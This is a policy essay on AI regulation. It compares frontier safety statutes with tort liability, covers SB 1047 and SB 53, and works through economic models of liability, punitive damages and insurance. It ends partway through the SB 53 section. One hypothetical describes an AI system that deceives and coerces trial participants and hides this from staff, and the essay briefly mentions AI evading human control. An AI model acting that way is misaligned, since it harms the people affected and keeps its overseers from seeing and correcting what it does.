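# Future and past harms in AI regulation: what safety statutes and existing law each cover

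## The argument for dividing the work between safety statutes and existing law

Two bodies of law bear most directly on AI safety in the United States. New safety statutes require companies to test their AI models, plan for dangers and report serious incidents. Older law, most of it written without AI in mind, lets injured people sue whoever injured them and lets public authorities act against dishonest businesses. A recurring argument in AI policy is that lawsuits under existing law should deal with the injuries AI has already caused, while new statutes should address catastrophes that have not happened.

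The history of elevators shows how the two kinds of law differ. By 1905 American courts were holding elevator owners to a general duty of care, so a passenger hurt in a fall could sue an owner who had neglected the machinery. Dickinson (2026) recounts in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures added detailed safety rules on the strength of ropes and the design of brakes, and that many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute. Owners had to follow those rules from the first day, even if no one was ever hurt.

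The rope requirement is an ex ante rule, a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs. The passenger's suit relies on ex post liability, a legal duty to pay or answer for harm after it has occurred. An essay on product liability for AI in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that a central public authority enforces ex ante rules, while the injured parties enforce liability. Liability still affects conduct beforehand, though indirectly, because an owner who expects to pay for a fall has a reason to buy a better rope.

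Most of the relevant existing law is tort law, the civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The usual ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A few activities carry strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives dynamite blasting and handling nuclear waste as examples and would add advanced AI. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products. Consumer-protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and public authorities do much of the enforcement.

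The safety statutes are narrower in scope than existing law. They cover catastrophic risk, defined by numerical thresholds for casualties or property damage, and apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### The argument and its missing premise

Call a harm realised if it has already happened to someone, and prospective if people anticipate it but it has not happened. The argument then runs:

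1. Existing law already reaches the realised harms of AI.
2. Existing law responds only after an injury, which is too late when the injury is a catastrophe.
3. New statutes should therefore concentrate on prospective catastrophic harm.

The word "reaches" in the first premise is imprecise. It may mean only that the law offers a claim for the injury, and Dickinson has good evidence for that. Defamation law, for example, has never required a human to compose the false words. A company is liable under rules that predate chatbots if it publishes a falsehood because it designed its chatbot badly, or if it keeps publishing the falsehood after a warning.

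It may also mean that victims can expect to win, which is much less certain. Dickinson himself describes a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there and hits another vehicle. Nobody may be able to tell whether a coding choice, the training data or an interaction between subsystems was to blame. Among the ways he lists for courts to handle such cases are strict liability and *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine under which a court presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. Another option he lists is to change nothing, leave the victim without an award and rely on private insurance. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reported in October 2026 that courts had barely ruled on who is responsible for AI systems that run out of control.

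The second premise is easiest to defend for the most extreme harms. *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, an early statement of the same division, holds that existing liability law, or minor variations on it, can handle current robots. That law could not handle a robot that caused a global catastrophe, because no legal system would remain to apply it. The thresholds in AI bills are far lower. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 covered, among other harms, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage, which courts would survive. At that scale the premise needs other support, such as evidence that developers could not pay for the damage or that the prospect of paying would not make them careful enough.

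Even if both premises hold, they show only that a statute on catastrophes is worth having. To conclude that lawmakers should *concentrate* on catastrophes, the argument also needs the premise that new legislation on realised harms would achieve little or do damage. Dickinson gives three reasons to think so: legislators know too little about a fast-moving technology, large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and agencies struggle to update rules. But these reasons are a problem for anyone who wants to divide the work, because they count at least as heavily against a statute on catastrophes, where legislators have no past cases to learn from.

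Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, reject the added premise. They argue that the same rules often address both present harms and future catastrophes. Their example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It can catch abusive output that would hurt a user today, and it can also reveal how much dangerous information the model contains. Where one test serves both purposes, a legislature gains little by limiting it to catastrophes. The example does not show that every rule does both, and Tokson and colleagues accept that many applications of AI also need their own rules.

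### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who contrast "present harms" with "future catastrophes" combine two separate questions, whether a harm has happened and how large it is. A harm of any size may have already happened or may still be to come.

| | Has happened | Has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | ChatGPT produced a false statement that an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, had gone to prison for bribery | A shop is about to launch a website with a hidden, pre-ticked box for a recurring subscription |
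| **Large** | Tobacco and opioids killed great numbers of people | Attackers use an AI model to shut down an electric grid |

The bottom left cell matters most for the argument because it holds injuries that were both realised and enormous, such as those from tobacco and opioids. DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial from October 2026, credits lawsuits with forcing the makers of both products to change how they did business. But the suits came after the deaths, so the complaint that liability arrives too late applies to familiar harms as well as new ones.

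Neither the size of a harm nor its novelty determines whether a legal duty applies before or after the harm occurs. The elevator statutes, for example, set rules in advance to prevent accidents that would hurt only a few people at a time. The essay in Lawfare notes that drugs and medical devices come under both kinds of law, since the Food and Drug Administration reviews them before sale and patients can sue afterwards.

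The phrase "present harm" is also ambiguous. It usually refers to a kind of harm that has occurred before, such as sexual deepfakes. But a statute against deepfakes cannot undo the ones already in circulation. It tries to prevent new ones, which are future harms just as an engineered pandemic is. The two differ in the evidence available to lawmakers. They can count existing deepfakes and interview the people in them, but for a pandemic they have to rely on expert judgement and tests of what models can do.

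One could also sort AI law by the interest at stake rather than by when the harm occurs. A legal scholar writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026) would shape legal duties around interests such as privacy, autonomy, equality or safety. Under that scheme, a chatbot that harms a child and a model that breaks into a company's computers both fall under safety, though only the second resembles the events that catastrophe statutes describe.

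### How much to leave to existing law

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, comes closest to making the argument in its plain form. The article mainly opposes putting all AI under strict liability. Henderson points out that an AI-enabled treadmill poses a different risk from an AI demolition robot, and that negligence and product liability have long adapted to new technologies. The article therefore concludes that those doctrines should handle most injuries. It leaves most losses that are not torts to insurance, and calls for "tailored, domain-specific legislation" where an AI activity could cause a catastrophe. That phrase fits a law on AI in chemical plants, for example, better than one on general-purpose models, so Henderson's support for frontier statutes is less certain than it first appears.

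Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also want different rules for different harms, but they do not reserve legislation for the catastrophic ones. Depending on the setting, they would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or a legislative scheme.

Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, divide the work differently. They accept the case for a separate statute on catastrophic risk but do not think existing law is enough for other harms, so they want a new federal law for each. For catastrophic risk they point to a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan which, as of June 2026, required frontier developers to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models. For consumer harms they point to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke,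 which would make companies that use AI assess its likely effects on consumers and try to reduce the bad ones before they occur, including harms far short of catastrophe. They also want Congress to affirm that existing consumer law applies to AI, so that AI companies do not get an exemption like Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

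Judge Glock, director of research at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, would rely mainly on the courts. He made the case in City Journal's *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026). In remarks that Townhall reported the same month, he said that AI companies should worry about paying for the harm they do rather than about satisfying a federal regulator, though he added that tort law was not the only way to deal with such harm. He said that a company whose AI brings down a power plant and blacks out much of a city "should have to pay for that". A blackout on that scale is close to what catastrophe statutes are meant to address, so Glock is disputing the second premise as well as the need for more consumer law. His position leaves open what happens when damages exceed the company's assets, or when an AI system does something alarming but injures nobody, as he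 thought had happened in the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

Dickinson goes further and argues as a matter of principle that legal responses "should come after the harm, not before the idea", because people judge better once they know what a problem looks like. He allows that new technology sometimes requires new law, but thinks courts can usually supply it by extending old doctrines. His AI examples are defamation, vehicle crashes and manipulative web design, where injuries are fairly small and happen often, so judges see many cases and can correct a bad rule. Rare catastrophes would not give judges enough cases to do this. His elevator story is also weaker evidence against ex ante rules than he suggests, since it shows that some of the statutes were silly but not that ropes and brakes would have been as safe without them. Dickinson says in a footnote that he worries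 less about such laws setting unwise safety standards than about industry capture and rules that lock in old technology.

Even some sceptics of regulation lack confidence in the courts. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* grants that case-by-case law would be hard to oppose if judges were expert and plaintiffs brought only good claims, but doubts that American litigation works that way. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* observes that tort law governs frontier AI largely because there is still so little ex ante regulation.

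### Senate Bill 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener and his allies used parts of the argument in 2024 to defend Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers to evaluate the safety of any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024). The start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz then campaigned against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

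Both firms had warned that the bill would expose developers to new liability. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that anyone harmed by a model, large or small, could already sue its developer in tort. He said that under the bill only the state's Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had skipped the evaluation or the precautions and a catastrophe had followed. He repeated the point in August on the podcast *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), calling developers' existing exposure "profoundly broader" than the bill's.

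Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered that tort exposure was narrower than Wiener claimed, because contracts govern most software use and courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss where a contract exists. The firm also objected to remedies in the bill that went beyond ordinary tort law, such as a court-ordered shutdown of a model. Its point about contracts is sound when a business customer's software fails, but it gives little protection to a developer whose model helps to poison strangers, who have signed no contract and whose loss is not purely financial. Wiener's comparison therefore holds up on who may sue and over which models and injuries. But it also implies that the bill's liability provisions added little to existing law, so the main reason to pass it was its duties to test and take precautions.

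Representative Zoe Lofgren criticised the bill on different grounds in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that it was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, denied that the bill came at the expense of present harms. He explained that the California legislature takes up proposals one at a time and that about 30 other AI bills were still moving through it. One bill he listed extended the crime of "revenge porn" to deepfakes, and another specified that child pornography laws cover AI-generated images. Both would have been unnecessary if existing law had plainly covered such images. Wiener relied on the first premise when discussing liability, but he did not believe that existing law could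 address every realised harm.

Andreessen Horowitz also objected that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports that Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor of the bill, had addressed that point at a town hall event with Wiener. Kagan agreed that the acts were illegal but said that this would not stop a terrorist organisation. For some risks, Kagan said, waiting to send someone to jail means that "the train has already left the station". Unlike the criminal statutes, which apply to the attacker, a duty to test applies to the developer before release, while the company can still change the model or hold it back.

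## Why lawsuits after the event may not prevent a catastrophe

Companies that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them, as the elevator owners did. So the fact that lawsuits come after the harm is, by itself, a weak reason to pass a catastrophe statute. The case for a statute is stronger if expecting to pay does not make developers careful enough when the possible harm is very large.

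Economists began studying that problem long before modern AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four conditions that bear on the choice between ex post liability and ex ante rules:

- whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm
- whether anyone would sue it
- how much each system costs to run

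Shavell thought that societies mostly choose sensibly on these grounds, leaving everyday accidents to liability and directly constraining activities that threaten health or the environment. Frontier AI does not fit neatly into either group.

### The four conditions applied to frontier AI

Developers know far more about their models than governments do, which is an argument for liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, made this argument in an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A regulator who writes a safety rule has to know which precautions work, and Weil thought that nobody yet did, including the leading companies. Liability leaves that problem to the developers, who are best placed to solve it. For example, a company that saw a one-in-a-million chance that a release would cause human extinction might wait six months for better tools for inspecting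 the model.

That advantage shrinks if developers misjudge the danger. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considered a case where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. Companies that underestimate the risk take too little care, even if they could afford to pay for the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a reason to expect this mistake in frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-backed founders who are prone to overconfidence.

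Developers' limited ability to pay weakens liability as a safeguard against catastrophe. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a disaster that killed a million people would cause about $10 trillion in harm. Courts tend to award somewhat less for a death, but no developer could pay anything close to $10 trillion.

Whether victims would sue depends partly on how a developer releases its model. Shavell was thinking of harms that are hard to trace or are spread thinly over many people, as pollution often is. The victims of a large cyberattack would have a strong reason to sue, but they would need to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can log what people do with a model on its own servers. It has no such log if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Publishing the weights is the riskier kind of release,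 but it can make the developer harder to sue.

Administrative cost again favours liability. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explains why with the example of restaurant sprinklers. A $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire would do $100,000 of damage. Checking whether a restaurant has the system costs $500. A regulator who inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, so once the sprinklers are in place, its expected cost is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. Random inspections would narrow the gap but not close it, because each new sprinkler system reduces the number of fires that courts have to examine but not the number of inspections.

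The saving on inspections matters less for frontier AI, where there are few companies to inspect and the possible harm is enormous. The example also assumes that the restaurant can pay for the damage from a fire. Shavell says regulation may be better when the injurer cannot pay or victims would struggle to prove what caused the harm.

### How limited assets reduce care

Shavell's 1983 paper puts the problem in a short formula. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the size of the harm. Society does best if the company chooses x to minimise

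x + p(x)h

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. Another dollar of care is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected harm by more than a dollar.

A strictly liable company with enough money does this sum without any instruction from the government, because it pays both parts. The trouble starts when its assets, w, are smaller than h. The company cannot lose more than w, so it minimises

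x + p(x)w

instead. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it is unable to pay the full damages that a court could award. It still takes some care, but only as much as it would take if the accident did w of damage.

Ramakrishnan gives a numerical example of how much difference this can make. A developer faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can cut that chance to 1% with a basic safety regime for $10 million, to 0.5% with an advanced one for $50 million, or to 0.1% with a comprehensive one for $200 million. The table shows the cost of each regime plus the expected loss, in millions of dollars, with the lowest total in each column in bold. The two firms are strictly liable.

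| Safety regime | Chance of harm | Total for society | Total for a firm with $20 billion | Total for a firm with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | 2,010 | 210 | **60** |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | 1,050 | **150** | 75 |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | **400** | 220 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society by a wide margin, but the firm with $20 billion stops at the advanced one. Moving to the comprehensive regime would cost the firm another $150 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $80 million, although the expected harm would fall by $800 million. The firm with $5 billion stops at the basic regime.

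The asset figures are hypothetical. Ramakrishnan uses a firm with $5 billion, and the richer one is there for comparison. With these regimes, a strictly liable firm would choose the comprehensive one if it had more than $37.5 billion in assets. That is far less than $200 billion, so liability can make a firm careful enough even if it could not pay for a whole disaster. This threshold depends on the price of the last precaution and how much that precaution reduces the risk.

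The chance of escaping a lawsuit affects a firm's behavior in the same way as a lack of money. If victims manage to sue only one time in four, the firm with $20 billion acts like the firm with $5 billion and drops to the basic regime.

The poorer firm expects to lose only $100 million if it takes no care, so no rule that makes it pay only after an accident will get it to spend $200 million on safety. A regulator who checked every model before release could get it to spend that much by threatening a fine of $200 million, which the firm can afford. The firm would be certain to owe the fine if it skipped the precaution, even though an accident would probably never happen. Inspection costs money too, but the comprehensive regime leaves society $650 million better off than the advanced one, and that sum would pay for a great deal of inspection.

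All this assumes that the regulator knows which regime to require. In Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could cause, so it sets one standard for everyone. Companies that pose less risk than average then take too many precautions, and those that pose more take too few. Shavell's usual remedy is to combine regulation with liability. Regulation sets a minimum, and the more dangerous companies go beyond it because they fear liability. The minimum can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone.

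But combining rules with liability works only if the threat of liability affects what companies do. If companies' assets are small enough compared with the harm, none does more than the rule requires, and the best standard is as high as it would be without any liability. This weakens the argument that tort law is a reason to keep frontier rules light, because tort law may do little to increase care among the companies, and for the harms, where the rules matter most.

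### Strict liability and negligence

Some advocates of stronger liability want to drop the requirement to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable and void any contract that forces others to cover the developers' losses. The institute argues that developers would then have a powerful incentive to make models safe before release.

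Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability may be the worse rule for harms that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would do $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. A strictly liable company with less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Weil describes the same effect in a Noema essay, writing that a company has "no further reason to care about additional increases in the potential harm" once an award would bankrupt it.

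Under negligence, a company can avoid paying if it persuades a jury that it took reasonable care. The safer release improves its chances, so it has a reason to choose that one. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives a company's chief lawyer more influence, because the lawyer can tell the executives that better testing might save the firm from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, and businesspeople and programmers make more of the decisions.

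Suppose everyone knows that a court would accept the advanced regime in the table as reasonable care. The firm with $5 billion can then spend $50 million and owe nothing after an accident. That is less than the $60 million total for the basic regime, so negligence gives the firm a reason to upgrade. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, and the firm does better to stay with the basic regime and risk losing everything. The firm with $20 billion would not comply either, since the advanced regime costs it $150 million in all. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive regimes. It does give some incentive, but on his figures not enough to get a firm with $5 billion to adopt the comprehensive regime, which is best for society.

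How much care a firm takes under the threat of a lawsuit also depends on how well it can predict what the court will demand. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied a company that could pay for any accident but did not know what standard of care a court would apply. Extra care makes accidents less costly and a finding of negligence less likely. If the standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes the odds of that finding, and the company may escape liability anyway, so it takes too little care. If the company can predict the standard fairly well, it may take too much care to avoid being found negligent. Their example of low uncertainty was car accidents. Their example of high uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology, and frontier AI is much closer to that.

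A safety rule set in advance can correct the shortfall by requiring a minimum level of care. Kolstad and colleagues found, as Shavell had by a different argument, that lawmakers should set this minimum lower than they would if there were no liability. Their result gives a reason to combine rules and lawsuits even for companies that will never go bankrupt.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, raises a different objection to negligence, arguing that it requires only well-established precautions. Nobody has established how to make a highly capable model safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice, cause a disaster and owe nothing. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for new precautions or delay the release. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can apply to the release itself. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a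 drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who said that nobody could have controlled its model. He would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model behaves egregiously.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how to account for benefits to outsiders. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers, but it may help defenders more. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the attacks without rewarding it for the defence, so Ramakrishnan expects it to hold back some models whose release would do more good than harm. Weil would address this by subsidising useful research. Ramakrishnan answers that even with a general subsidy, the developer would still have a reason to block any particular capability that might lead to a lawsuit.

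### Testing, disclosure and companies facing ruin

Shavell's condition about knowledge favours liability because developers understand their models best. Ramakrishnan's most important objection is that liability can discourage them from learning more. If a company tests a product and finds a danger, the results may help a plaintiff prove that the product caused an injury. They also show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Careful testing can help a company's defence too, but companies have learned from lawsuits over toxic chemicals that they may be better off not testing.

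Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but federal agencies can require tests or reports from them. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for frontier AI. He considers the gap especially serious because hardly anyone outside the companies has the expertise or access to study the models, and because people still understand little about some of the worst dangers, such as an AI system that evades human control.

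Switching to strict liability would not solve this problem. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness, so evidence of it would matter less, but it could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Proof that the model caused the injury would become more useful to plaintiffs, so the company would have more reason not to gather it.

Ramakrishnan also objects that the threat of lawsuits may not deter a developer that has already caused a disaster. Suppose a developer learns that its model has caused damage greater than its assets, and the trial may be years away. If the company acts cautiously, it will probably go bankrupt, but if it rushes out a more powerful model, it may earn enough to survive. A second disaster would cost it little, since it has almost nothing left to lose. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The chance of a government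 bailout would not remove the temptation, because the directors could still expect to lose their money and standing if the company failed.

A negligence rule slightly weakens the temptation to gamble, because the company has some hope of winning the first case and reckless behaviour in the meantime could turn the jury against it. Ramakrishnan gives no example of an AI developer that has gambled this way. He argues from what a self-interested company would do. He acknowledges that narrow self-interest does not explain everything frontier developers do, but he sees no reason to expect them to be much more selfless than other manufacturers of dangerous products.

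Legislatures could change some of these incentives through liability law. Ramakrishnan suggests making a developer pay extra damages if it failed to look for a harm and disclose it, or never hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors might have to pay personally if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. He doubts that these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to let independent experts or officials check that they do so before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he had written in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

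### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a harm too large for anyone to pay for. He would have courts collect damages before such a harm occurs. When an AI system causes a small harm that its developer can pay for, in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

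He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and conceals this from the staff. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000 for the harm itself.

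Not every injury says equally much about the larger danger, so Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* adjusts the shares with a formula:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for, here $2 billion. CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of the payable harm, here one hundredth. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all payable injuries. If EP equals EA, the award is $20 million. If EP is only a fifth of EA, the award is $4 million.

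The example works fully only if a small accident is certain to come before a large one. Suppose there was only a one-in-ten chance of the small accident. Before the trial began, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk valued at $2 billion. To restore the full incentive, the court would have to award $20 billion, which many developers could not pay either. Vox reports a more extreme case from Weil's work, in which a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction leads to punitive damages of $61.3 billion. Punitive damages were supposed to avoid the problem of awards too large for developers to pay, but awards of that size run into it again.

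American courts could not award even the $2 billion under existing law. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove about an AI developer, and that courts dislike awards many times larger than the plaintiff's loss. In his example the ratio is 200 to 1. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned an award with a ratio of 145 to 1 and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. At 9 to 1, the trial participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages between them, less than 5% of the expected loss from the catastrophe. The Court added that the limit may be lower where the ordinary damages are substantial. At 1 to 1, the punitive damages would be $10 million.

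Utah's highest court had defended the award in that case partly on the ground that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. It resembles Weil's because, under both, the defendant would pay in one case for harms that it will never pay for in others.

A second U.S. Supreme Court decision, *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), is an even more direct obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in ordinary damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about other smokers in Oregon. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case. It had previously allowed courts to consider potential harm when judging the size of an award, but it explained that this meant potential harm to the plaintiff. A jury may consider a risk to the public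 as evidence that the conduct was especially blameworthy, but may not add separate damages for that risk. In Weil's example, almost all of the $2 billion is for risk to people outside the case.

Weil says that state courts or legislatures could make his reform. They could drop the malice requirement, but they cannot override the federal Constitution. A legislature might do better to charge developers for catastrophic risk directly, through a tax or a civil penalty paid to the state. This approach would not rely on private lawsuits, and officials would have to estimate the risk themselves.

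The risk of a catastrophe is hard for anyone to estimate. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty and have to decide earlier, before any system has failed. Juries would hear rival experts, and the juries' errors would matter little as long as their estimates were not consistently too high or too low. He suggests that the experts rely on tests of whether a model could cause a catastrophe and whether it would. According to Ramakrishnan, however, liability discourages developers from running those tests. Weil would partly prevent that by judging developers on what they should have known as well as what they knew.

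In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that his proposal fails if catastrophes are unlikely to be preceded by smaller harms for which damages could be paid. It also fails if the cheapest way to avoid small accidents leaves the large risk untouched, as when a developer teaches a model not to deceive patients but does nothing about more ambitious deception. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem. He still supports the plan, and Harvard Law School's announcement of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists its parts as strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

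### Where liability insurance helps and where it runs out

Insurance can spread a loss that would bankrupt one company, but it may not make that loss less likely, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting customers, leaving them to bear part of each loss, charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them. Some insurers have audited their customers or paid for safety research, but others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to fill in checklists and hide information.

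Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks when insurance does more good than harm, and expects it to help most with catastrophes that strike people other than the insured company's customers. Customers will punish a company whose product keeps hurting them, so the market already gives it a reason to prevent everyday failures. They put much less pressure on it to prevent rare disasters that harm outsiders, and executives tend to underestimate such disasters.

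But companies can buy only limited insurance against disasters. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars, and Trout estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of cover by combining several policies. In 2024, Weil estimated the limit at about $10 billion, enough for roughly 1,000 deaths at the value that American regulators place on a life. His own paper had assumed that companies could insure up to $1 trillion, though he said that limit needed more study.

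If the law made the firm with $5 billion buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer could see how careful the firm was, a fair premium would be $200 million with the basic regime, $100 million with the advanced one and $20 million with the comprehensive one. The firm would now choose the advanced regime, as the richer firm did. Having its own $5 billion at stake on top of the cover would not change that choice. Insurance would have halved the chance of disaster, but the firm would still have no financial reason to buy the comprehensive regime, because nobody would charge it for most of the $200 billion. If the insurer could not see how careful the firm was and charged every customer the same, the firm might not even choose the advanced regime.

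Existing insurance policies also leave out many of the events that catastrophe statutes are meant to address. Trout reports that they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer will pay for a single error, however many people it hurts. Most policies did not mention AI when Trout wrote in 2025, and brokers expected them to cover most of the AI losses seen up to then, such as those from chatbots' false statements. But insurers had begun to add AI exclusions. By November 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Trout warned that if insurers adopted such terms widely, coverage for everyday AI losses could also shrink quickly.

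Using 2025 finances, Trout also asked which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because their main assets were staff and software, which creditors cannot easily sell. Their survival would have depended on whether investors put in more money or withdrew. OpenAI's revenue had grown about eighteenfold between 2022 and 2024, so a 2025 assessment of either company may be out of date. The $20 billion liability is also a tenth of the loss in Ramakrishnan's example.

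Trout concludes that compulsory insurance should cover catastrophes, not routine losses. The scheme should encourage a specialist insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly, so that each has a reason to watch the others. It should also stop developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. The largest developers have more assets than any policy they could buy would cover, so Trout expects the scheme to help with them mainly by countering overconfidence and the pressure to race.

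Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as another model in 2024. It requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps their liability, so the public bears the losses above the cap. Weil objects that this arrangement suits an industry whose dangers regulators know how to control. For frontier AI, he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, because he sees liability mainly as a way to prevent catastrophes and secondarily as a way to compensate victims.

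Wider liability would make insurance more expensive, and consumers would pay part of the cost through higher prices. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, observes that many injured people already have health insurance. If the company must insure against the same injury, its customers pay for a second layer of cover. Strict liability could then leave people worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer. This objection is strongest for common injuries that health insurance would have covered, and much weaker for a disaster whose losses exceed what both kinds of policy cover.

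Under Weil's version of compulsory insurance, developers would need more cover as their models' dangerous capabilities grew. A developer that could not find an insurer or raise enough money to insure itself would have to keep the model off the market. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation, since the duty to insure is a rule that applies before any harm occurs.

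## What laws on catastrophic AI risk require

California's and New York's laws mainly require frontier developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they have written and tell the state about certain incidents. The European Union also requires companies to reduce the risks. Neither state sets a level of safety that a model must reach or requires developers to insure against catastrophes.

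California acted first, with Senate Bill 53. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that required transparency from companies without giving the state regulatory control.

### The companies and risks that SB 53 covers

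Coverage depends first on computing power. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

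A risk is catastrophic under the law if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of the model, would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
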